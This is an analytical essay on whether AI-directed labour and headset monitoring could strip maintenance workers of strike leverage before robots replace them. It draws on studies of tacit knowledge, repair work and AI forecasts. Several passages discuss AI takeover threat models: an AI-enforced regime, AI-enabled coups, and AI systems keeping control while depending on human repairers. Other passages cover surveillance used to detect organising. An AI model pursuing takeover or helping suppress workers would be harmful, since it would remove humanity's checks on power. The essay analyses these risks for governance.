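# Do AI guidance and workplace monitoring weaken maintenance workers' bargaining power before robots replace them?

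## What gives maintenance workers bargaining power

Maintenance workers, or maintainers, inspect, adjust, repair or replace machines to keep them running, while operators use the machines to make things. In some workplaces maintainers have had far more influence than their rank would suggest, because a broken machine stops production and few other people can fix it. Sociologists have studied this influence since the mid-twentieth century.

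Maintenance workers' bargaining power matters for AI governance because it could constrain an AI-enforced regime, in which AI systems would carry out most of the rules in place of officials, police and soldiers. Rulers have always depended on such people, who have sometimes refused orders. A regime that no longer needs them still needs its computers, which require a lot of maintenance. Processors fail, coolant pumps wear out, and backup batteries lose capacity. The factories that make replacement chips need even more maintenance. Until full automation, when machines do all the work including their own repair, people have to make these repairs. Those people may have leverage, meaning the ability to win concessions or block an order by credibly threatening to stop work. The question is whether they would keep it until robots can do their jobs, or lose it well before then because of AI instructions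 and workplace monitoring.

### What maintainers do

A chip plant has hundreds of machines that deposit, pattern, etch and measure thin layers on silicon wafers. Technicians spend much of their week on routine servicing. At set intervals, they open a machine, clean the chamber, replace worn seals and pump parts, pump the chamber back down to vacuum and run test wafers before production resumes. Other crews maintain the ultrapure water, process gas and filtered air systems that the whole plant shares. In a data centre, routine work means replacing failed drives and power supplies, changing filters, testing generators and checking the cooling loops for leaks.

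Written procedures cover most of this, but they are less help in diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. For example, wafers from one machine may start to show a defect although every sensor reading is within its limits, or a group of servers may drop out for a few minutes every afternoon. The cause may be a worn part, a botched repair, a software change or a problem upstream in the water or power supply. The technician has to guess the cause, test the guess without making matters worse, and decide whether the machine can keep running in the meantime.

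The same person often does both routine maintenance and major repairs, and the two compete for time. Efficient Plant's *The Case of the Gloves* (2001), a trade magazine article, describes a mechanic responsible for eight machines. His own department's managers pressed him to work faster when he did routine maintenance, and the production managers and operators complained when he turned to major repairs. A newcomer with good instructions can take over routine servicing fairly easily, so a maintainer's job security probably depends more on diagnosing faults.

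### The French tobacco factories

The best-known study of maintenance workers' power is the sociologist Michel Crozier's account of the French state tobacco monopoly, which he calls the "Industrial Monopoly" in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, retells the case and quotes Crozier at length. A French teaching case, *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, supplies many of the survey figures. The firm had fourteen factories according to Kuty, but thirty according to the teaching case. Crozier studied three plants near Paris intensively, then ran a quicker survey in two-thirds of the factories across the country and found much the same pattern.

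Each workshop had between 60 and 120 production workers, about four-fifths of them women, and roughly a dozen maintenance men. A shop chief supervised the production workers, while the maintenance men reported to the plant's technical engineer. The maintenance men had passed difficult trade tests, and each was solely responsible for setting, servicing and repairing three machines. Only large repairs were sent outside the plant.

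Rules governed almost everything else. Head office in Paris set the output norms. Seniority decided who worked at which post and who had to move when a post became vacant. Most production workers came from lists of people with a legal claim to state employment, such as war widows, and every category of staff had complete job security. A director could not hire or dismiss anyone. Selling the product was also routine.

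The rules specified who repaired a broken machine, but they could not specify how serious the fault was or how long the repair should take. The man assigned to the repair decided both, which gave him power over the operators because their pay depended partly on how quickly he chose to work. Production workers received full pay only if they reached 85 per cent of the norm, whatever the reason for a shortfall. If a machine was stopped for less than an hour and a half, they had to make up the lost output by working harder. If it was stopped for longer, they went to an annex for duller and worse-paid work, or moved to another machine under the seniority rules. Only 33 per cent of production workers said that the maintenance men did what they could to repair machines quickly.

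The maintenance men took care to keep things this way. They hid the machine drawings and taught one another their skills on the job. Their know-how was thus tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words or manuals. Some of it was no doubt hard to write down, but some had been on paper until they took the paper away. They also defended their exclusive right to repair the machines. A few shop chiefs could have made small adjustments themselves, but the maintenance men cited the regulations to stop them. The maintenance men also held the leading posts in both of the factories' unions, to which three-quarters of the production workers paid dues.

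The maintenance men's relations with the shop chiefs were openly bad. Nearly half of the maintenance men called the chiefs incompetent. A third of the chiefs said the same of the maintenance men, but another third refused to answer, which Kuty takes as a sign of how awkward their position was. Most chiefs had given up and put their energy into life outside the factory. Higher up, the technical engineer had similar power over the deputy director, who officially ran production but could start nothing important without the engineer's approval.

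In one incident, a technically able shop chief newly arrived from private industry saw an important piece of equipment fail. The maintenance man took off a few parts, declared the fault serious and said that production would have to stop until he found the cause. The chief lost his temper, set to work on it himself and found a minor fault caused by bad upkeep of a single part. He demanded a punishment. The technical engineer refused to hear him, and the director thanked him warmly for his zeal but advised him to drop the matter for lack of proof. The chief soon left the firm. The director later told Crozier's researchers that if he had punished the maintenance man, the whole maintenance department would have struck at once with the engineer's support and shut down the factory, and head office would very probably have abandoned him rather than face the unions over so small an affair.

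The maintenance man's skill did little to protect him in this story, since the shop chief found the fault and he did not. He was protected because his colleagues would have walked out for him, an engineer backed them and head office did not want a fight. The story is also a single anecdote, told by a director defending his own decision, about a strike that never took place. The maintenance men also had advantages that few employers would tolerate: the director could not dismiss them, and nobody else was allowed to touch their machines. Even so, they felt insecure. Kuty attributes their constant aggression towards management to their knowledge that their influence had no official standing and that others resented it.

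Plants also have some choice in how they organise repairs, so the machinery alone does not determine how much power maintainers have. Bourrier (1996) applied Crozier's method to maintenance in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* and found that the two plants pursued reliability through quite different strategies.

### From one factory to a general theory

Crozier concluded more broadly in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a later chapter of the same book, that where nearly everything is predictable, people who control one of the few remaining sources of uncertainty gain power over everyone it affects. The fewer such sources remain, the more power those people have. In his introduction, Crozier described it as a paradox that progress in standardisation seemed to bring "an increasing dependence on the indispensable human means".

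If Crozier's argument applies to a heavily automated data centre, the last human repairers there should be very powerful, because the machines have made everything around them routine. But he held that experts gain from tight regulation only "as long as their own task cannot be rationalized", so the repairers would lose their advantage if someone found a way to make repair itself predictable. He also acknowledged that his model rested on French cases, so it can't be used to measure how large the effect would be elsewhere.

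Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, built the idea into a theory of why some departments of an organisation have more say than others. They proposed that a department's power comes from a combination of three things:

- **Coping with uncertainty:** the department deals with unpredictable events that would otherwise disrupt the work of others.
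- **Centrality:** other departments' activities depend on what it does.
- **Substitutability:** the harder it is for anyone else to do its work, the more power it has.

Bargaining power depends on the combination of coping with uncertainty, being central to production and being hard to replace. A research laboratory copes with plenty of uncertainty, but a factory can usually run for months without one. Loading dock workers are central to the flow of goods, but other people can learn to load lorries in a day. The tobacco maintenance men scored highly on all three, although the factory's rules were much of the reason they were hard to replace.

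Some evidence supports the theory. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled in 1989 that the team had tested it on small breweries and packaging factories, chosen because each had the same simple set of departments, and had obtained clear results. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) found only partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. However, the theory concerns influence between departments in the ordinary running of an organisation, and a department with a large say in the budget may still be unable to sustain a strike.

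*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) separates associational power, which workers get by forming unions, parties and similar bodies, from structural power, which they get simply from their place in the economic system. It gives two sources of structural power: a tight labour market and a strategic location within a key industry. Silver's *Forces of Labor* treats these as distinct kinds of bargaining power. According to a summary by the socialist group Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century, marketplace power comes from scarce skills, full employment or other income to live on, and workplace power comes from a group of workers' position in the production process.

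Skilled maintainers often have both marketplace power and workplace power, but a worker can have one without the other. A technician with a rare qualification can ask for a higher wage because rivals would hire him, even if his plant has large stocks of finished goods and his absence would stop very little for a while. A less skilled technician who maintains a data centre's only cooling loop could shut down the whole building, though the company might be able to replace her within a week. Anything that makes repair skills less scarce directly reduces marketplace power, but it does not change how much the data centre depends on its cooling loop.

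### Three conditions for leverage

For maintainers to have leverage over an employer or a ruler, three things must hold at the same time.

Maintenance workers have bargaining power only if stopping work harms their employer. In the tobacco factories, a broken machine cut output at once. Elsewhere the harm may take longer to appear because a facility has a buffer, which is the time it can keep running on spare parts, stock and backup equipment after its maintenance workers stop work.

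Maintenance workers have bargaining power only if substitutes are slow to arrive. A strike starts to hurt the firm when replacement time, which is how long it takes to get a substitute workforce doing the job adequately, exceeds the buffer. Scarce skill is the obvious cause of delay, but not the only one. The tobacco firm had at least one capable substitute standing beside the broken machine, but its own regulations kept him from working on it.

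The workers also have to be able to act together before anyone stops them. A manager can discipline a technician who refuses an order alone. The tobacco director backed down because he expected the whole department to walk out.

AI guidance affects how quickly an employer can find substitutes. In AI-directed labour, people follow step-by-step instructions from an AI that sees and hears what they do, so an employer might put a newcomer on a job that once took years to learn. Monitoring affects whether workers can act together. Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, call uncertainty "the basic resource in any kind of bargaining", and add that an organisation's leaders can offset technological uncertainties by creating others through authority, legal constraints and control over channels of information. A manager who learns through monitoring that three people are discussing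 a strike can move or dismiss them before it starts. Neither guidance nor monitoring has much effect on the damage a completed stoppage would do, which depends mostly on the machines and on how many spares are in the storeroom.

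## The case that leverage is lost before robots arrive

The case for an early loss of leverage combines the effects of AI guidance and workplace monitoring. In its strongest form it goes as follows:

1. AI can supply the expertise for a repair while a person supplies only the hands.
2. Almost any able-bodied adult could then do the work, so an employer could replace a striking maintainer in days, where training a successor used to take years.
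3. The cameras and microphones that let an AI guide a worker also record that worker, so managers can learn of organising or sabotage early.
4. Guidance requires better software but no better robots, so it will be ready years before full automation.
5. Skilled maintainers will therefore come to bargain like unskilled workers under surveillance, years before robots can do their jobs.

A firm facing a strike only has to keep its most important machines running for longer than the strikers can go without pay. Guided newcomers may be able to do that even if they are slower and clumsier than the people they replace, as long as there are plenty of them.

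No single writer makes this whole argument. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI will direct human labourers before it replaces them with robots, and they describe the sensors the AI would use. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks people with no training could do skilled physical work under AI direction. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee agree that this could happen well before full automation but disagree about how many people it would take. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) covers government surveillance and the replacement of strikers by AI. The idea that a guidance headset would expose organisers and the conclusion about maintainers' bargaining power are inferences from these sources.

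### Separating planning from doing

Long before AI, employers had reasons to separate the thinking in a job from the physical work. The mathematician Charles Babbage explained the economics in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). If one person makes a whole product, the employer must hire someone skilled enough for the hardest step and pay that person's rate even during the easiest. An employer who splits up the work can buy only the skill each step needs. In his example, a pin factory, daily wages ran from fourpence-halfpenny for a boy to six shillings for the best-paid man. He calculated that the pins would cost more than three times as much if one skilled worker made them from start to finish, even at the same speed.

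Repair work is hard to split this way. A technician may spend most of a week changing filters and one hour on a fault that nobody else could diagnose. The firm cannot tell when that hour will come, so it pays for a skilled person all week. An AI adviser that was always available would remove much of this difficulty, because the firm could pay an ordinary wage for the manual work and use the AI's expertise only when a fault turned out to be hard.

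Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, made the separation of planning from manual work a method of management. In *Shop Management* (1903), he proposed moving brain work out of the workshop and into a planning department. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he made managers responsible for collecting workers' unwritten knowledge and reducing it to rules. Workers then received written instructions describing each task and how to do it.

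One of Taylor's examples was a maintenance job, overhauling a set of boilers. It cost $62 on average when the men worked for a day wage without an instruction card, and $11 when they had a card that set out the whole job. The change from day wages may account for part of the saving, but the example shows that even in 1903 an employer could take some of the skill out of maintenance by writing it down.

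A boiler overhaul is much the same each time, so Taylor could write the instruction card in advance. A card helps far less with a fault its author did not foresee, and such faults gave the maintenance men in Crozier's tobacco factories their advantage. An AI that could see the machine and answer questions might in effect write a new card for each fault during the repair. Repair would then become the kind of rationalised task that, on Crozier's account, no longer gives an expert power.

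Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, combined the ideas of Babbage and Taylor in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the classic account of deskilling, or redesigning a job so that it needs less skill. He argued that managers who monopolise the knowledge of how to do a job can hire cheaper people. They can also dictate each step, because the workers no longer know enough to dispute it.

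For maintenance workers, losing control may matter more than the lower wage. If an AI diagnosed faults and estimated repair times, workers like those in the tobacco factories would lose the two decisions that gave them power.

Braverman's account explains why employers would want to deskill repair work. It cannot show that workers would fail to prevent it, because he deliberately left workers' organisation and resistance out of his book.

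### Hands for an AI

Shulman described a similar division of labour on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He imagined a world with abundant AI but too few capable robots, in which workers are "more valuable for their hands than their heads". A worker with no training in the field would wear a smartphone on a headset, and the AI would see and hear through it and coach the worker's movements. Billions of suitable phones already exist.

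He argued that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it on physical movement. If AI did the looking and deciding, and office workers moved into manual work, a rich country could increase its supply of manual labor about tenfold.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman applied the idea to chip manufacturing. Expanding the workforce is one of the biggest obstacles to rapid growth for chip makers, and Shulman said this is because of a shortage of skills and training, not of people. Workers who did the physical tasks under AI direction would overcome that shortage, but chip technicians would then lose their marketplace power.

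Others who work on AI expect something similar. In *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”*, Al-Sibai reports that Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, described a "really scary future" in which AI can do everything except physical tasks and gives people orders through earphones and camera glasses. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks superintelligent AI might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone before robots take over, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview. Both predictions are about AI that is far better than people at almost all mental work. Only trials can show how well a novice with a headset would cope with an unfamiliar fault.

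If guidance did work that well, its effect on a strike would depend on how long it took to replace the strikers. Suppose a data centre could run for three weeks without its maintainers, and would need a week to recruit substitutes and two years to train them. The maintainers would be in a strong position. If guidance cut the training to three days, the substitutes would be at work after ten days, eleven days before the three weeks ran out. Most of the remaining delay would come from recruitment, security checks and travel, which better repair instructions would do little to shorten.

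Some who expect AI to widen the pool of substitutes think it will still exclude many people. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could let more people do high-stakes work now done by elite experts, such as medical care, but he has in mind people who already have "complementary knowledge". In a chip plant, that might mean that an electrician or a car mechanic could take over a vacuum technician's work, but a shop assistant could not. This would still weaken the technician's bargaining position, but the employer would have to find and hire tradespeople during a strike.

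AI could also make skilled workers more valuable. The Hamilton Project (2026) calls technologies "pro-worker" if they make human skills and expertise more valuable, and argues that AI could help workers take on new tasks and acquire new expertise. A guidance headset might do this by helping an experienced technician repair a wider range of machines. But the employer usually owns the headset, and could give it to experienced technicians in normal times, to everyone's benefit, then hand it to newcomers if the technicians went on strike.

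### Why employers would adopt it

AI-directed human labour could be very profitable, so employers would have reason to adopt it even if they weren't trying to weaken maintainers. Davidson and Hadshar treat it as the first stage of what they call an industrial explosion, a period of very rapid growth in physical production. In the second stage, robots replace human physical labour and build more robots without human help. In the third, microscopic machines build things at the scale of atoms. AI-directed labour comes first because it needs progress only in AI's mental abilities, which they expect to improve faster than robots.

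They propose that workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could follow what they did in real time. It could then give each worker specific advice, find improvements for whole factories and industries, and coordinate many people on a complicated project. They estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold before human limits stopped further gains. The estimate multiplies three factors:

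| Source of extra output | Estimated gain | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | Studies of output within firms imply that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Many people move from mental work into manual work |

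The product is twelve, which they round to about ten. They call the work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain. The first factor is particularly doubtful for repair work, since the studies behind it cover a selection of mostly manual jobs, and the best workers may owe their lead partly to strength, dexterity or effort, which instructions can't supply. Still, even a twofold total gain would give firms a strong reason to buy the headsets.

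The growth in the number of manual workers affects bargaining power most. If AI takes over office work, many former office workers will need jobs, and some would presumably be willing to replace strikers.

Lower bargaining power need not mean lower pay. Davidson and Hadshar note that wages for physical labour might rise at this stage, though they are less sure of this if the supply of manual workers grows a lot. They also think wages might become more equal, because AI direction would make it easier to substitute one worker for another. Suppose a chip technician earns $60 an hour and a general labourer earns $20, and guidance then lets each do the other's job. Both might end up earning $45. If demand for physical labour grew fast enough, both might earn $70, and the technician would be better paid but much easier to replace. A general shortage of labour would help people who wanted a raise,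 since they could threaten to work elsewhere. It would be less help to a crew that wanted to block an order, because the employer could outbid other firms for a few dozen substitutes.

### How long before robots

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, have debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this as a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people, which would require robots, mines, power plants and chip factories that ran and repaired themselves. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects robots to spread slowly because they are hard to make cheap, durable and easy to repair.

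Cotra then asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people would do unskilled physical labour to keep a population of AI systems running, without specialist chip-plant workers. They would wear head cameras and earpieces so the AI could direct them.

Lee agreed that something like this could come "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. His agreement is useful evidence because he is so sceptical about robots. If robots take as long as he expects, AI could direct human maintainers for a long time while still needing them to do the work.

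But Lee thought a thousand people would be far too few, and suggested tens of millions. If a thousand bodies were enough, he reasoned, the AI could manage with poor robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra explained she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, much as a few people still pick things up and put them down in almost fully automated factories. Lee still disagreed, saying that someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help. He later said he did not know whether the total was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

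The mine in Chile is a problem for the claim that almost anyone could be a substitute. When a conveyor breaks, the mine can use only people who are nearby or can get there before its buffer runs out, even though billions of people could wear a headset. At a remote site with a small population, the existing maintainers might keep much of their leverage even if their skills were worth nothing. A data centre on the edge of a large city would have far more potential substitutes nearby.

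Lee said the arrangement would work "if you had willing human bodies", but he also doubted that people would put up with it, and he hoped they wouldn't. He did not give a reason. People already accept close direction in some jobs, and many might accept it from an AI if the pay were good. But Lee was describing a society in which AI made all the high-level decisions, and people might resist that more strongly than a headset at work.

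Davidson and Hadshar also think that firms could in principle introduce AI-directed labour quite quickly, but that the actual pace will depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. An authoritarian government could override some objections by ordering people to take part. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and the power to compel labour could plausibly be part of that advantage.

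The length of the period before robots take over is much less certain than its place in the sequence. Shulman expects it to be very short. In his account, people directed by AI, along with converted car factories and existing industrial robots, would produce enough robots in less than a year to do more physical work than humans do. Maintenance workers would then lose their leverage only months before their jobs, which would contradict the claim that they lose it years earlier. Lee's slower forecast supports that claim much better.

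### Surveillance and strikes

AI guidance requires nearly continuous recording, because an AI cannot tell a worker which bolt to loosen unless it can see the bolt. Davidson and Hadshar present this as a way to advise and coordinate workers. They concede that raising productivity this way might reduce freedom, but they do not connect the recordings with organising.

An AI that guides a technician's work can also monitor it. If it has told her to tighten a fitting, it can check that she did, so she would find it hard to leave the fitting loose on purpose. It can compare her repair times with those of a hundred other people, so a deliberate slowdown would stand out. If she discussed a walkout while working, her microphone would pick that up too. An employer would once have needed almost as many reviewers as workers to go through everyone's recordings, but AI could do it cheaply. Forethought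 similarly argues that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let them use those powers more fully, including for surveillance.

Workers can still talk after they take off their headsets, unless the employer or the state also watches them at home. They may also have good reasons to work slowly or ignore an instruction, so an employer who treated every deviation as sabotage would punish many innocent people. How much organising the monitoring would detect is an empirical question, and the argument that workers lose leverage early is weaker if it detects little.

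Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. If someone seized power with the help of AI, strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect because the new ruler could replace the people involved with AI workers. The paper considers AI that could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers, so its claim about strikes mainly applies to a time when robots can already do maintainers' jobs.

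AI-directed labour could cost maintenance workers some of their leverage before robots can replace them. If a pump technician went on strike, a ruler without a capable robot might send a conscript guided by AI through a headset. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. A regime that had automated its police and officials but not its repairs would be in a similar position.

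Whether the people doing those repairs could resist depends on how many refused. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring automation by how far output in a sector would fall if all the people in it stopped working. In every major sector so far, output would fall by 100 per cent. AI guidance alone doesn't change that figure, because guided workers are still people. It mainly reduces the output lost when one crew walks out and another can replace it. A regime with enough headsets could therefore dismiss any single crew that disobeyed, but would still be in serious trouble if the replacements refused too.

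## The case that unwritten skill keeps some workers indispensable

The argument that maintenance workers will lose leverage early depends on AI being able to supply a skilled maintainer's knowledge. Skeptics say that much of this knowledge is unwritten and that some of it can't be written down. If so, an AI trained on manuals would give good advice on ordinary faults but poor advice on the rare ones that stop production. An employer could replace every striker within a week and still have nobody able to restart the plant. On this view, the few people who can handle the worst faults stay indispensable until a machine can handle those faults without human help, however many AI-guided newcomers are available.

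Most of the evidence comes from studies of how scientists and repair technicians learn their work. These studies show how long capable people can struggle with a job when they have the documents but not the experience. That bears on how long it would take to replace workers, although the studies were not about strikes.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out among a million without being able to say how. A technician who can hear that a pump is about to fail may be just as unable to explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's phrase leaves it unclear whether people could never tell what they know or just haven't told it yet. The difference matters to employers because they may be able to get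 knowledge that workers just haven't told yet by paying someone to ask questions.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge and ranks them by how hard they are to make explicit.

The weakest kind is relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone made the effort. A technician may know that a certain valve sticks in damp weather but never have thought it worth recording. The machine drawings that Crozier's maintenance men hid would also count. An AI with a camera and a microphone could capture much of this knowledge by watching repairs and asking about them.

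Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but the person cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing, in which the rider corrects an imbalance by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody can ride by calculating this curve, but Collins notes that a robot with faster reactions might, and concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success changes nothing about what a human cyclist knows, and that Collins has described the task rather than the rider's knowledge of it.

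That objection is relevant to AI guidance because a formula for balance would help an employer who had a robot, but not one who had only a newcomer and a headset. A camera can record how an expert fits a vacuum seal without recording how hard she presses. Even if a sensor measured the force exactly, the newcomer would still have to practise applying it.

Collins calls the most resistant kind collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by belonging to a group. A technician might need it to decide whether a faulty machine can run until the weekend. The technician has to know what the operators will put up with, which warnings the plant's engineers take seriously and when breaking a rule is acceptable, all of which change over time. Collins argued in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a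 society. But he allowed that AI might acquire an equivalent if it learned to understand speech and recognise objects well enough, and a guidance headset would need an AI that could do both.

*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes that the third kind exists. It argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting with one another, which doesn't require knowledge that belongs to the group as a whole. If so, an AI that took part in enough conversations might learn what a new recruit learns.

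At present, AI systems have access to few of those conversations. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new expert knowledge forms mostly through conversation within closed groups, while language models learn from what people have written. Their example is a group of gravitational wave physicists who decided to ignore a professionally written paper. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and they took the paper's hostility to relativity as a sign that the author was a crank. An outsider with only the text would have had trouble recognizing this.

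Collins and Thorne describe a lack of access more than a lack of intelligence, and they say their arguments cannot rule out future developments. An AI could learn what two technicians said to each other at lunch if a headset stayed on, but not through better reasoning alone. Workers who kept such talk private would be protecting their bargaining power as well as their privacy.

### The photocopier technicians

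The best evidence on unwritten skill in repair work comes from Julian Orr's study of Xerox photocopier technicians in the 1980s. Orr, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, took its three-week course on one of its copiers, then followed technicians on their calls. He published his findings in *Talking About Machines* in 1996, and Brand retells the study at length in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*.

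Xerox had already tried something like AI-directed labour with paper service manuals. According to *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992), its official position was that technicians needed only to be able to read and use hand tools, because the manual would direct everything else. For each fault, the manual gave a decision tree in which each test result led to another test or to a part that needed replacing. Xerox adopted this system after the Vietnam War, when the supply of military-trained technicians dried up and it planned to hire less skilled people. It soon dropped the hiring plan but kept the manuals.

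The trees worked badly on hard faults. The engineers who designed the copiers had written them, so they didn't cover problems that appeared later in customers' offices. One senior technician told his colleagues about a new circuit board that Xerox had fitted because electrical shorts kept burning out the old one. With the new board, a short in a part called a dicorotron crashed the machine and produced an error code that could have many causes. For that code, the manual listed several other components to replace but never mentioned dicorotrons. If a technician kept restarting the machine, it occasionally showed a second code, whose entry in the manual led straight to the fault. He and a colleague had needed four hours to discover this.

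Orr called these accounts war stories, and found that the technicians relied on them far more than on the manual. They also used evidence that no manual covered. One technician began a call by looking through the wastepaper bin for spoiled copies, which showed that the customer had reported the wrong fault. *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), a review of Orr's book, adds that the technicians made most diagnoses by feel or sound, which is hard to teach in writing. Customer misuse caused about half of the faults.

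Xerox's researchers thought that technicians who strictly followed the manual, replacing the machine whenever its decision tree had no more steps to offer, "would have drained Xerox of customers". A worker with hand tools and fixed instructions was therefore a poor substitute for an experienced technician, at least on the faults that mattered most.

However, an AI adviser would not be fixed in the same way, and passing on the dicorotron story took no special talent. The technician explained the fault to his colleagues in about a minute. His explanation was relational knowledge, and an AI listening to the conversation would have learned it when they did.

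Xerox's researchers later collected a lot of this knowledge. They first built an AI system to help with diagnosis, but technicians who saw it in 1991 said it covered only common faults they already knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that the technicians wrote and checked themselves. In France they compared 40 technicians who had an early version with 40 similar technicians who did not. After two months, the Eureka group's parts costs and average service times were both about 10 per cent lower. Eventually all 25,000 of Xerox's service technicians could use Eureka, so a discovery that had taken two people four hours could be shared with all of them in a short entry.

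The French trial compared trained technicians with other trained technicians, so it cannot show how much the tips would have helped a novice. The database also depended on technicians' willingness to share what they knew. They turned down payment for tips and asked to be credited by name. One veteran had stopped making suggestions years earlier, after the company published his idea under someone else's name. When Xerox gave technicians in Colorado two-way radios, they insisted that managers not listen in. If technicians expected their tips to be used to train their replacements, they would probably share much less, and an employer would then have to record them at work or do without the tips.

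### Copying a laser and a bomb

Some know-how is harder to pass on because the people who have it don't know which parts matter. Collins found an example in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that already worked in American laboratories. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, nobody succeeded "by using only information found in published or other written sources". Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. Even a scientist who had built one working laser had difficulty building a second.

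One wire in the laser, the top lead, had to be short because of its effect on the electrical circuit. Early builders did not necessarily know this. Those who copied a working laser made the lead short because the original's was short, but someone working from a written description might easily make it too long. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this counts as knowledge, since nobody seems to have known it.

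A detail like this would slow down substitute workers. An AI could not have learned it by interviewing the experts, but it might have noticed the short leads before the scientists did if it had compared photographs of many working and failed lasers. For a fault that occurs once every few years, though, there would be few photographs to compare.

Nuclear weapons are a larger example. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that building them takes skills that exist only in the people who have practised them and would die out if no new generation learned them. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer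 than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

Missing skill explains only part of those four years, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. This weakens the comparison with a strike, since an employer trying to outlast one would accept crude repairs that held for a month.

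In the mid-1990s Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their simulation programs, some up to a million lines long, had not removed the need for human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Their programs were much less capable than current AI, but the interviews show how small a group of experts can become in a field that a government considers vital.

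The United States later lost some of this know-how. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency responsible for the warheads had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. By the time the agency needed to make more, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the Fogbank problems cost $69 million.

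The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos laboratory journal, reports that the new team reconstructed the process from historical records and produced a purer material than the original. The warhead needed the missing impurity, so the team had to change the process to put it back. As with the short lead on the laser, following the records was not enough to reproduce an essential detail.

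Fogbank is a weaker example than it first appears. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's findings are evidence of terrible management, not of a lack of expertise. GAO did put much of the blame on management. The agency opened its new Fogbank plant about a year late, almost exactly as long as the warheads were delayed, and made too little use of the pilot plant. Only $22 million of the $69 million went to fixing production, while $23 million went to developing an alternative material and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited.

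The agency eventually made usable Fogbank without most of the people who had made it before, but this took most of a decade from the decision to restart. Few facilities could wait even a tenth as long for a repair. A strike would be a much milder loss, since the machines would still be there and would have been running the day before.

### If every chip worker vanished

In his debate with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee considered a much more extreme loss, in which every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He said thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

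Lee guessed that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks and still need people partly because machines sometimes break. If so, the remaining jobs would be those that depend most on experience. He said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

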